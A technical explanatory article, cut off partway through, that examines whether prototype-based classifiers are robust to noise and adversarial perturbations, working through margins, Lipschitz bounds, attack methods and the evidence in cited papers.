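# Are classifiers that compare inputs with prototypes robust to noise and perturbations?

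## What prototype classifiers are and what robustness means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of several classes. A prototype classifier stores typical examples, called prototypes, and its output depends only on the distance (or similarity) between the input and each prototype. The usual neural network classifier ends instead with a weighted sum of features. Researchers became interested in prototype classifiers partly because the comparison is understandable, and partly because they expected such classifiers to be robust, meaning that small changes to the input would not change the label.

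Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Text Classification*, write that the decisions of prototype networks are robust because noise and perturbations are "better reflected in the computed similarity to familiar prototypical patterns". A changed word or phrase should move a text only slightly, so that it still resembles the same patterns. They cite Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, for this. Hong and colleagues measured accuracy on six sets of reviews and surveyed 111 people on how well they understood the explanations, but ran no experiment with noise or attacks. The claim is therefore a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism, and the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, including the tests that Sourati and colleagues went on to run.

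### Classifying by the nearest prototype

The simplest rule gives an input the class of its closest prototype. Suppose a botanist wants to tell willow leaves from beech leaves by length and width. The willow prototype is 10 cm long and 2 cm wide, and the beech prototype is 7 cm long and 5 cm wide. A new leaf is 9 cm long and 3 cm wide. Its straight-line distance is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 to the willow prototype and √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 to the beech prototype, so the label is willow. If the botanist measures the length half a centimetre too short and the width half a centimetre too large, the measurements become 8.5 cm and 3.5 cm, which are equally far from both prototypes. As long as both errors stay below half a centimetre, the label stays willow.

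Sourati and colleagues trace the approach to prototype theory in psychology. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) treated a category as having a prototype (its "clearest cases, best examples") and other members that range from better to poorer. An older view held that every category has a definition and that everything meeting it is an equally good member. Rosch and Mervis asked 400 students to list the attributes of everyday things, and found that the items people rate as most typical, such as a chair among furniture, shared the most attributes with the rest of their category.

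An experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele in 1968 comes closer to what a classifier does. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they took an arrangement of dots as the prototype, moved each dot at random to make distorted versions, and taught participants to sort these versions into categories. The participants never saw the prototype during training, yet they later classified it better than new distortions and only slightly less accurately than the distortions they had practised on. According to the abstract, reproduced by the company Psychology Software Tools, participants who had learned more varied patterns were better at classifying highly distorted new ones. Psychologists still disagree about the explanation, because people also remember individual cases and may compare new things with those rather than with an abstracted prototype. The distortions were random,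 so the experiment did not test displacements chosen to mislead a particular participant.

In machine learning, the idea became learning vector quantization, which *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Rees and colleagues, 2018) dates to Teuvo Kohonen's work of 1988. Each prototype is a vector (a list of numbers) with a class label. For each training example, the basic version moves the nearest prototype closer if it has the same class and further away if it doesn't. In 1995, generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ) replaced this rule of thumb with a differentiable loss, a quantity that training can reduce step by step by following its slope.

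Comparing raw pixels works badly for complex images, since two photographs of the same bird may have few pixel values in common. Prototype classifiers therefore commonly use a neural network to turn the input into a vector, called its embedding, and compare it with prototypes that are vectors of the same kind. In the design of Sourati and colleagues, the network computes the embedding of a text and its distance to every prototype. A final layer combines these distances into a score for each class, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the prototypes and at least part of the network together. Other designs skip the combining layer and give the input the class of the nearest prototype. Both kinds of design measure distances between embeddings, and Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, point out that a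 network may turn a tiny change in the input into a large change in the embedding.

### How this differs from weighing features

An ordinary network also computes an embedding x, but its last layer is linear. For each class k it multiplies the features by weights a_k, adds a constant b_k, and outputs the class with the highest score a_k · x + b_k. The contrast with distances is smaller than it sounds. Saralajew and colleagues write out the squared distance between x and a prototype w_k:

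‖x − w_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 w_k · x + ‖w_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which prototype is nearest. The remaining terms form a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. In the leaf example, a leaf is nearer to the willow prototype exactly when its length minus its width is more than 5 cm, which is a linear rule.

With one prototype per class, the two kinds of last layer divide the space with the same sort of straight boundary. But the constant in a linear layer is free, while in the distance rule the prototypes fix it. A class with several prototypes can also have a boundary with corners, and training may put the prototypes, and the embeddings around them, in places where a linear layer would not have put its boundary. Distances also provide information that a linear score lacks. A rhubarb leaf 40 cm long and 40 cm wide lies about 48 cm from both prototypes,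 which is a good reason to call it neither willow nor beech, whereas the linear rule only gives the side of the line it is on. But if a nearest-prototype classifier with two classes and one prototype for each resists small changes better than a linear one, the cause must be where training put the prototypes and embeddings, since the form of the rule is the same.

### What "robust" can refer to

Robustness can mean several largely unrelated properties. A classifier may be robust to random noise, meaning changes that don't depend on the classifier, such as Gaussian noise (a small random amount added to every pixel), compression artefacts or typing errors. It may be robust to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to make it err. Some authors use the word to mean rejecting foreign inputs, like the rhubarb leaf. Others mean that a method learns well even when some training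 examples are mislabelled.

Random noise and adversarial perturbations of the same size can have very different effects. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained why for a weighted sum. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the weights have average size m, and each pixel can change by at most ε. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε shifts the sum by 784 × ε × m. If each pixel instead rises or falls by ε at random, the changes mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and if the weights are all of roughly equal size, a typical shift is only √784 = 28 times ε × m. The attacker's shift is therefore 28 times as large as a typical random one, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

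Training on noisy images also does little to prepare a classifier for an attack. A neural network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained without special measures misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images. Training with random changes of plus or minus ε to each pixel lowered the error rate only to 86.2%. Training a larger network of the same kind on adversarial images lowered it to 17.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function network, an early distance-based classifier that gives a class a high probability only near a stored centre. On images of random noise, which show no digit, the network never gave any digit a probability above one half, whereas a plain linear classifier did so for 59.8% of the images. On adversarial versions of real digits, the network was wrong 55.4% of the time and the linear classifier 99.9%. The network's average confidence in its mistakes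 was only 1.2%, so it could still be useful in a system that may decline to answer. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune" because their confidence is low when they are wrong, but this network was not robust in the stricter sense of getting the label right.

The claim about familiar patterns concerns random noise and adversarial perturbations, so a classifier's ability to reject foreign inputs or tolerate wrong training labels is not evidence for it.

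### Measuring a perturbation

An adversarial test must limit the size of the perturbation, because otherwise the attacker could replace one picture with another. Tests on images usually limit the perturbation's length, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm (l-infinity) is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The measuring error that brought the leaf to a tie had an ℓ∞ size of 0.5 cm and an ℓ2 size of about 0.71 cm.

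Figures measured in different norms or on different sets of images are not comparable. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 8/255 as the standard ℓ∞ limit, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size is hard to see, but applied to all 3,072 numbers in a photograph, it has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. On MNIST, where pixels are nearly all black or white and people can read the digits through much larger changes, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed an ℓ∞ size of 0.25.

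Text has no such natural scale, so researchers measure the share of words changed. In examples from Sourati and colleagues, "breeze" becomes "wind", "leaves" becomes "lEaves" and "rescue" becomes "Res©ue". The attacker is supposed to preserve the meaning, but limiting the share of changed words does not guarantee this. In another of their examples, "Engineer" becomes "operation".

### Attacks and what they show

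A white-box attack is a harder test than a black-box attack because the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error changes with each part of the input. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or prepares the perturbation on another model and hopes it also works on the target.

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, changing every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the total change back within the permitted size. The Carlini-Wagner attack is designed to find the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake. Its inventors, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, used it on a defence whose proponents had reported that attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time. According to Khan and colleagues, it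 succeeded every time.

Experimenters report the results of an attack in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly after an attack of a stated size. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify. Attack success rate can make a weak model look robust because it leaves out the inputs the model got wrong before the attack. For example, if a classifier is right on 90% of clean inputs and an attack flips a third of those, its attack success rate is 33% and its robust accuracy is 60%. If another classifier is right on only 60% of clean inputs and the attack flips a fifth of those, its attack success rate is lower, at 20%, but its robust accuracy is also lower, at 48%.

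Both numbers depend on the strength of the attack, since a stronger one can only make the model look worse. Gradient masking can make a model look more robust than it is, because gradient-based attacks fail even though damaging perturbations exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how easily it can arise. One model produced such extreme scores that the computer rounded nearly all of its gradient to zero, so PGD had no direction to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made the attack work again.

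Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two self-adjusting versions of PGD, another white-box attack, and a black-box attack that needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. It has since become the standard tool of RobustBench, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the field's reference benchmark.

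## Why distances to prototypes might resist small changes

Advocates of prototype classifiers have a mathematical argument for robustness that covers every possible attack, whereas testing one attack shows only whether that attack succeeds. If a point moves by a certain length, its distance to any other point changes by at most that length, so a small perturbation can change the distances to the prototypes only a little.

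### From distances to a margin

Suppose a nearest-prototype classifier labels an input correctly. The nearest prototype of the right class is at distance d⁺, and the nearest prototype of any other class is further away, at distance d⁻. An attacker then adds a perturbation of length r. By the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), every distance grows or shrinks by at most r. At worst, the right-class prototype ends up at distance d⁺ + r and a wrong-class prototype at distance d⁻ − r. The label stays the same as long as d⁺ + r is smaller than d⁻ − r, which means

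r < (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2

The quantity on the right is the margin. It costs almost nothing to compute, because the classifier needs both distances anyway.

For example, let class A have a prototype at (0, 0) and class B a prototype at (10, 0). An input at (3, 4) is 5 away from the A prototype and √65 ≈ 8.06 away from the B prototype, so its label is A. Its margin is half the difference between these distances, about 1.53, and no perturbation shorter than that can change the label to B. The perturbation actually has to be at least 2 long to reach the boundary, because the points equally far from both prototypes form a vertical line through (5, 0).

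The margin is less than 2 because it is based on the assumption that the perturbation moves the input straight away from one prototype and straight towards the other. This is possible only if the input lies on the line between them. For example, an input at (3, 0) lies on that line. Its distances to the prototypes are 3 and 7, so its margin is 2, which equals its distance to the boundary.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the exact distance to the boundary between two prototypes that are D apart. This distance is ((d⁻)² − (d⁺)²) / (2D), which equals the margin multiplied by (d⁺ + d⁻) / D. That factor is at least one, again because of the triangle inequality, and can be large. For an input at (3, 40), the margin is only 0.25, but the boundary is 2 away. A small margin may mean only that the input is far from both prototypes in a direction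 that doesn't affect which one is closer, so it doesn't show that the input is vulnerable.

The formula predates the interest in adversarial perturbations. Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues introduced it in 2002, in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm*, to bound how often a prototype classifier errs on new examples. It gives the distance that the prototypes can move before an input's label changes, and they proved that the input can always move at least as far before it reaches the boundary. They preferred the formula to the input's distance to the boundary because that distance was hard to compute in their setting and could jump when a prototype moved slightly.

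Voráček and Hein showed that the guarantee depends only on the triangle inequality. It therefore holds even for distances that involve no coordinates, such as the number of single-letter edits between two words, provided that the same distance measures the perturbation. But some common measures of closeness violate the inequality. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 0.29 for vectors 45 degrees apart and 1 for vectors 90 degrees apart, so two 45-degree steps add up to less than one 90-degree step. Sourati and colleagues tried both Euclidean and cosine distance in their text classifiers, and the argument doesn't apply as it stands to the cosine version.

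### A linear layer has a margin too

With one prototype per class and Euclidean distance, the nearest-prototype rule is itself linear, as the expansion of the squared distance showed, so nothing so far is a reason to prefer prototypes to a linear last layer. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) gives the weights for prototype w_k as 2w_k and the constant as −‖w_k‖². In the example, class A always scores 0 and class B scores 20x₁ − 100, where x₁ is the first coordinate. The rule picks B when x₁ exceeds 5, the same boundary as before.

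A nearest-prototype rule remains linear in the original embedding even when an extra linear step comes before the comparison. A lemma in *From Link Prediction to Linear Community Detection* (2026) covers a case in which a linear map with a constant added turns each embedding into a list of scores, and the classifier then finds the nearest prototype among such lists. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), who advocate prototypes, also derived in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* that the boundary between two of their prototypes "is still linear". They concluded that such a rule is not robust, mainly meaning that it cannot reject inputs from unknown classes, and added another term to the training loss for that reason.

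Conversely, an ordinary linear layer can be rewritten as a nearest-prototype rule. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, add the same vector to the weights of every class, which changes all scores by the same amount and leaves the predicted class unchanged. They choose the vector so that all the weight vectors become equally long. The class with the highest score is then the class whose weight vector is nearest to the embedding. The number of features must be at least the number of classes minus one. The construction leaves out the constants b_k, but one can treat them as weights on an extra feature that always equals 1. *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams* (2022) keeps the constants and describes a linear layer as a nearest-prototype rule in which each class may have a fixed amount subtracted from its squared distance.

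With two classes the equivalence is easy to see. Take any straight boundary, pick a point on one side, and mirror it to the other side. A nearest-prototype classifier with those two points as prototypes has exactly that boundary. Since any point will do, many different pairs of prototypes give the same classifier, and they give different margins for the same input. These three pairs all put the boundary at 5:

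| Prototypes | Distances from (3, 4) | Margin | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) and (6, 0) | 4.12 and 5 | 0.44 | 2 |
| (0, 0) and (10, 0) | 5 and 8.06 | 1.53 | 2 |
| (0, 4) and (10, 4) | 3 and 7 | 2 | 2 |

The three classifiers agree on every input and resist every perturbation equally well. An attacker has to overcome the distance from the input to the decision boundary. The margin is a lower bound on that distance, and how tight the bound is depends on where the prototypes are.

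For a linear layer, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculate that distance by dividing the gap between the scores of the predicted class and each competing class by the length of the difference between their weight vectors, then taking the smallest result. In the example, the scores at (3, 4) are 0 and −40 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 20, so the exact distance is 40 / 20 = 2.

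Khan and colleagues' prototype classifier uses one prototype per class, so its rule is linear, and the linear layer they compare it with has a margin that anyone can compute exactly. This makes it hard to accept their explanation for the classifier's robustness, which is that a nearest-prototype rule has its own margin while a linear layer followed by softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) has none. They also test a linear support vector machine (SVM), which chooses its straight boundary to leave a large margin. They treat the SVM as having a margin, although they note that its decision function has the same form as a linear layer.

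Perhaps they mean that GLVQ aims for a large margin and ordinary training doesn't. That is a better argument, but it concerns training, and classifiers without prototypes can also be trained for a large margin. Crammer and colleagues found that the basic version of learning vector quantization is nearly gradient descent on the hinge loss, which penalises small margins and is also used by SVMs. Sourati and colleagues write that prototypes "implicitly maximize the margin between classes" and cite Voráček and Hein, but Voráček and Hein's classifiers have large margins at least partly because they are trained explicitly on a lower bound for the smallest successful perturbation. Also, if two linear rules on the same embedding differ in measured robustness, the only reason may be that the attack was less effective against one of them.

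### Several prototypes per class

Using several prototypes per class gives the decision boundary corners, which a single linear layer cannot do for two classes. Crammer and colleagues point out that with enough prototypes, the boundary can approximate any smooth curve. To change the label, an attacker must bring the input closer to some wrong-class prototype than to every prototype of the right class, so adding a prototype of the right class can increase the change the attacker needs to make.

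Suppose class A in the example gets a second prototype at (6, 8). The input at (3, 4) is 5 away from it, just as it is from the first, so the margin stays at 1.53. Before, moving the input two units to the right, to (5, 4), was enough to reach the decision boundary. Now that point is closer to the new A prototype than to B. The nearest point that is as close to B as to either A prototype is (5, 2.5), which is 2.5 away from the input. The second prototype has therefore increased the distance to the boundary by 25%, but the margin formula doesn't reflect the increase. Voráček and Hein compute such distances exactly by solving an optimisation problem for each wrong-class prototype.

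An extra prototype for class B, however, can only move the boundary closer to this input or leave it where it is. If every class gets more prototypes, the net effect depends on where training puts them. Crammer and colleagues' bound on the error rate also gets worse as the number of prototypes grows, and they conclude that too many may hurt performance on new examples. There is therefore no general reason to expect more prototypes to make a classifier more robust, so the number is worth testing.

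### When the distances feed another layer

In networks like that of Sourati and colleagues, a further layer combines the distances to all prototypes into class scores. Let v_ak be the weight of the distance to prototype k in the score of class a. A perturbation of length r changes each distance by at most r, so the gap between the scores of two classes a and b can change by at most

r × Σ_k |v_ak − v_bk|

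The label therefore cannot change as long as r is smaller than the score gap divided by this sum. In the special case of the nearest-prototype rule with two prototypes, each class's score is minus the distance to its prototype. The weight differences are −1 and 1, so the sum of their absolute values is 2 and the formula gives the familiar margin, half the difference between the two distances.

Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change the guaranteed radius, because the score gap also grows tenfold. The radius shrinks when the weights are large but their contributions to the gap mostly cancel. If the score gap is still 3.06 but comes from 64 prototypes (the largest number that Sourati and colleagues tried), each with a weight difference of 1 or −1, the guaranteed radius falls from 1.53 to 3.06 / 64, or about 0.05. This is a worst case, because one perturbation can rarely change all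 64 distances by the full r in the most harmful way. If the directions from the input to the prototypes are all at right angles to each other, a small perturbation can change the gap by at most √64 = 8 times its length. That would give a radius of roughly 0.4, which is still smaller than the 1.53 guaranteed with two prototypes.

Sourati and colleagues argue that using several prototypes protects the classifier against noise and attacks, because the prototypes represent different aspects of a text's meaning. This could be true for random errors, which may raise some distances and lower others. But an attacker can look for the change that moves the heavily weighted distances in the wrong direction together, and the architecture doesn't limit the size of those weights.

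The claim of robustness rests on the idea that an input gets the label of the prototypes it most resembles. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, point out that this need not hold when the weights are unconstrained, because a large weight can make up for a weak resemblance. They give the example of PIPNet, an image classifier from 2023 that compares parts of a picture with learned patterns. After training on photographs of birds, it had an average weight of 14.1 for the class blue jay and 8.7 for green jay. With such weights, a similarity of 0.5 to a blue jay pattern adds about 7.1 to the blue jay score, while a similarity of 0.7 to a green jay pattern adds about 6.1 to the green jay score.

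Their own last layer avoids this by treating the weights as probabilities. It first converts each distance d into a similarity, for instance exp(−d/σ), where σ sets how quickly the similarity falls off. A perturbation of length r can change this similarity by at most r/σ. For each class, the absolute values of the weights on the similarities add up to at most 1. If σ is the same for all prototypes, each class score can therefore change by at most r/σ, and the gap between two scores by at most 2r/σ, however many prototypes there are. Saralajew and colleagues prove a robustness guarantee for this layer when it works directly on the input. Even with the constraint on the weights, a very small σ would make the layer sensitive.

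### Random noise is the easier test

The margin argument is of little use for random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel on an MNIST digit of 784 pixels has a typical length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, far more than the margins in the examples above, so the triangle inequality guarantees nothing. Yet a classifier can handle such noise well, because only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can change the prediction. In any one direction, the noise has a typical size of 0.3. If a flat boundary is 1 away from the image, the noise pushes the image across it about once in 2,300 attempts. An attacker who knows the direction needs a perturbation of length 1, about an eighth of the length of the noise.

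The same thing is visible in the distances. If n is the noise, the squared distance from the noisy image to a prototype w is

‖x + n − w‖² = ‖x − w‖² + 2 n · (x − w) + ‖n‖²

The last term is about 71 here and is the same for every prototype. The middle term differs between prototypes but averages zero. Distances of 5 and 8.06 typically become about 9.8 and 11.6. The image is now farther from every prototype, but the order of the distances usually stays the same, and a nearest-prototype rule uses only that order. A network that feeds the distances into a further layer may be less robust, because an increase common to all the distances cancels only if the weights for each competing class have the same sum.

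All of this applies equally to a linear layer, as the factor of 28 for a weighted sum of 784 pixels has already shown. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that linear classifiers with d input features tolerate random noise about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to boundaries that don't curve too much and to attackers who can search only part of the space. An attacker restricted to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the smallest one. When they tested this prediction on four image networks, the average perturbation needed was within 10% of the predicted length, even when the attacker had just 1% of the dimensions. These were standard convolutional networks, so one would expect a classifier to tolerate noise but be vulnerable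 to attacks whether or not it uses prototypes.

Noise tests give some information about attacks. For a flat boundary, the error rate under Gaussian noise determines exactly how far away the boundary is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example for CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the typical noisy image is 5.54 away from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away. Most of the networks in the paper came close to this relationship. A network trained on adversarial examples departed from it the most, and its errors were further away than the relationship predicts.

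They also apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. Among all classifiers with the same error rate under a given kind of noise, one with a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy image as far from an error as possible. The corners that extra prototypes make possible can therefore increase this distance only by lowering the error rate.

But noise tests soon stop being useful as classifiers get better. With the same noise, a flat boundary at distance 0.5 leads to an error about once in 3.5 million attempts, and one at distance 1 practically never does. A test on ten thousand noisy images would almost certainly find no errors in either case, even though the second classifier resists perturbations twice as large. A prototype network that does well on blurred, compressed or noisy inputs may therefore still be easy to attack, and finding out requires an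 attack or a proof.

### What an embedding network does to the margin

So far, the attacker has directly changed the vector that the classifier compares with the prototypes. In a deep prototype classifier, the attacker changes the input to an embedding network, which may enlarge the perturbation before the comparison. The network's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs.

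Khan and colleagues state the consequence as a theorem, which they call "somewhat trivial". If the last layer keeps its label for every change to the embedding up to length e, and the network stretches distances around this input by a factor of at most L, then the classifier keeps its label for every change to the input up to length e / L. This is because a change of that size moves the embedding by at most L × e / L = e.

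If e is the margin of 1.53 from the example and L = 10, the guarantee covers perturbations up to a length of 0.153. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, changes each pixel by about 0.005, or slightly more than one of the 255 steps of brightness in a standard image file. With the same prototypes and margin but L = 1000, the guarantee covers lengths only up to 0.0015, which is less than the effect of changing one pixel by one step.

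A large margin between embeddings therefore doesn't by itself show that a classifier is robust. If one multiplies all the embeddings and prototypes by ten, the margin and L both grow tenfold, and every input keeps its label and its robustness. Reducing L doesn't necessarily help either. As Khan and colleagues note, a network that stretches distances less also tends to put the classes closer together, which reduces the margin. If L = 0, the network maps every input to the same point and can't tell classes apart. Training has to increase the margin relative to L to make the classifier more robust.

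The theorem's lower bound may be very loose, because L measures the network's largest stretch, which may occur in a direction that does not lead towards another class. Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, so no known method is fast enough in general. Measuring the stretch on random perturbations underestimates L, because they rarely point close to the worst direction, which is also why noise is easier to withstand than an attack. Suppose a network stretches one direction by a factor of 1000 and leaves the other 783 unchanged. A random perturbation has only about 1/28 of its length in the stretched direction, so it typically grows by a factor of about 36. Training methods that limit the stretch on randomly chosen neighbours have the same problem.

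The theorem doesn't require prototypes and applies equally to a linear last layer, using that layer's exact distance to the boundary. Hess and colleagues derived a similar bound for ordinary networks, using class centres constructed from the weights. Under their bound, a small perturbation can change the label only if the network stretches distances a lot, two class centres are close together, or the embedding is far from its class centre before or after the perturbation. The usual training of a linear layer doesn't specifically keep embeddings near a centre. The label depends only on which region an embedding falls into, and softmax confidence may be high even when the embedding is far from the centre.

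This suggests that training with distances could still help by changing the embedding network. Hess and colleagues trained existing networks further to pull each embedding towards the average of its class, and replaced softmax with a confidence score that falls with distance from the class centre. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the number of images vulnerable to a one-pixel attack by a factor of 2.7 to 6.8. However, a one-pixel attack is a narrow test. The method also changed both the embeddings and the last layer, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from measuring distances.

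## Convolutional prototype learning: an early result and what it measured

Two years before Hess and colleagues, Yang and colleagues trained a network to pull embeddings towards class centres. Researchers have since cited their method, convolutional prototype learning, as evidence that prototype networks withstand noise. Yang and colleagues motivate the method with two failures of ordinary image networks. Tiny changes to an image can change the predicted label, and an image from a class absent from the training data still gets a confident label. They blame both failures on the softmax layer, which assumes that every input belongs to a known class. Their experiments cover unknown classes and scarce training data, but none perturbs an image.

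### How the classifier works

The embedding network is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters all over an image. It turns the image x into features f(x), and the image gets the class of the nearest prototype. Yang and colleagues tried four training losses. In the one they used for MNIST, each prototype m gets a probability proportional to

exp(−γ ‖f(x) − m‖²)

where γ sets how fast the probability falls with distance. Training raises the probability of the right class. With one prototype per class, this is a softmax over linear scores, except that the prototypes fix the constants.

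This loss depends only on how the distances compare. An image that is 40 away from its own prototype and 60 away from every other one already gets a probability of practically 1, so nothing pulls it closer. Yang and colleagues therefore add a prototype loss:

λ ‖f(x) − m‖²

Here m is the nearest prototype of the correct class, and λ sets the strength of the pull toward it. The features of each class then form a compact cluster, and an input whose features fall in the empty space around the clusters probably belongs to none of the trained classes.

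Yang and colleagues added the prototype loss because they did not consider a linear boundary robust, but the boundary between any two prototypes is still straight with this loss. The loss changes how the features lie around the prototypes, which helps the classifier reject inputs that belong to none of its classes. Whether it also helps against perturbations depends on how much the network amplifies small changes in the input, which Yang and colleagues did not measure.

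### What the experiments found

The method was slightly more accurate than softmax on clean images. It classified 99.33% of MNIST digits correctly, against 99.08% for softmax, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points higher across four networks.

The most striking result concerns rejection. Yang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits and then showed it both new digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The network was supposed to accept the digits and reject the photographs, and it did so by comparing its confidence with a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more photographs but also more digits. Yang and colleagues tried two measures of confidence for the prototype network, the probability of the predicted class and the distance to the nearest prototype. These are some of their results:

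| Network and measure of confidence | Digits accepted | Photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, probability | 99.14% | 25.17% |
| Softmax, probability, stricter threshold | 75.49% | 98.02% |
| Prototypes, probability | 99.21% | 96.31% |
| Prototypes, distance | 99.20% | 99.99% |

The prototype network achieved most of the improvement even when it used probabilities. These have almost the same form as softmax probabilities, so the improvement probably came from training, most likely from the prototype loss. A softmax network trained with a similar loss might have done as well. Center loss was already available, and Yang and colleagues took their network design from the paper that introduced it, but they did not include it in the comparison. The task was also fairly easy, because a photograph of a truck looks very little like a handwritten digit.

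In another experiment, they added one class of CIFAR-10 photographs to the trained digit network. Without retraining the network, they used the average of the new class's features as its prototype. Accuracy on all eleven classes was between 99.20% and 99.24%, compared with 99.27% on the digits alone. Being able to add a class without retraining is a practical advantage of prototypes, although the experiment has no softmax baseline.

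Yang and colleagues also count learning from few examples as a kind of robustness. With 3% of the MNIST training images, about 1,800 digits, the prototype network reached 94.9% accuracy and the softmax network only 50.8%. Both networks reduced each image to two features, so that Yang and colleagues could plot them. Over five runs, the softmax network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, against 0.6 for the prototype network. Softmax training seems to have been unstable in this unusual design, so the gap could be much smaller in a network with more features.

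*Radial Prediction Layer* (2019), which proposes a different replacement for softmax, does include an attack on MNIST digits. As the perturbation grew, the proposed layer lost much less accuracy than softmax. But the attack was the single-step FGSM, and gradient masking could produce the same result.

### How the paper became evidence about noise

Sourati and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues several times for the robustness of prototype networks, once to support their argument about the benefit of using several prototypes. But Yang and colleagues used one prototype per class in all their robustness tests. They tried more in only one experiment, on clean CIFAR-10 images, where accuracy was 90.7% with one prototype per class and between 90.4% and 90.7% with two to five.

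Sourati and colleagues also write that standard networks separate classes with hyperplanes (flat boundaries) that are "prone to noise", again citing Yang and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues' prototype classifier separates classes with hyperplanes too, and their objection to hyperplanes is that these boundaries don't help to reject unknown classes.

One of Sourati and colleagues' results suggests that the prototype loss could make classifiers less robust. Their text classifiers have a similar loss, which pulls each training example towards its nearest prototype, and giving it more weight made the classifiers easier to attack. The compact clusters that help to reject photographs of trucks may therefore make a classifier more vulnerable when someone changes a few words in a review. Text and images could differ, but the result is a reason not to treat compactness as a sign of robustness.

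They also cite two papers on guarantees for nearest-prototype classifiers, including Voráček and Hein's, to support their general claim that prototypes are robust in computer vision. Those two papers do concern adversarial perturbations.

The other source for their argument, the paper by Hong and colleagues, describes a text classifier called ProtoryNet. It compares each sentence of a review with the prototypes and keeps only the similarity to the nearest one. A recurrent network then processes the sentences in order and predicts whether the review is positive or negative. Hong and colleagues did not test ProtoryNet with noise or attacks. Their closest result is that accuracy is not very sensitive to training settings, such as the weights of the training losses.

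ProtoryNet may be sensitive to small changes in wording. If a sentence is almost equally similar to two prototypes, changing one word may switch which of them is nearest. The recurrent network then receives zero for the old prototype and a large value for the new one. If the two prototypes affect the prediction differently, the label could change. Giving the network all the similarities would avoid this abrupt change, and Hong and colleagues found that doing so raised accuracy on unaltered reviews by about one percentage point.

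They also warn that a sentence and its nearest prototype may differ in meaning. In one of their examples, a remark was about a Starbucks where people get their coffee and go, and ProtoryNet matched it with a prototype about buying vegetables, a spinach pie and a ginger cookie. Such mismatches make it harder to argue that a slightly altered text keeps its label because it still resembles the same familiar pattern.

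Other researchers have distinguished robustness to outliers, meaning inputs unlike the training data, from robustness to perturbations. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, credit prototype methods with the first kind. To make their own network resist perturbations, they train it on adversarial images as well.

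### Rejecting an input and labelling it correctly

An image from outside the known classes usually has features far from every prototype because nobody has altered it to bring them closer. An attacker, however, can alter a genuine image so that its features move towards a prototype of the wrong class.

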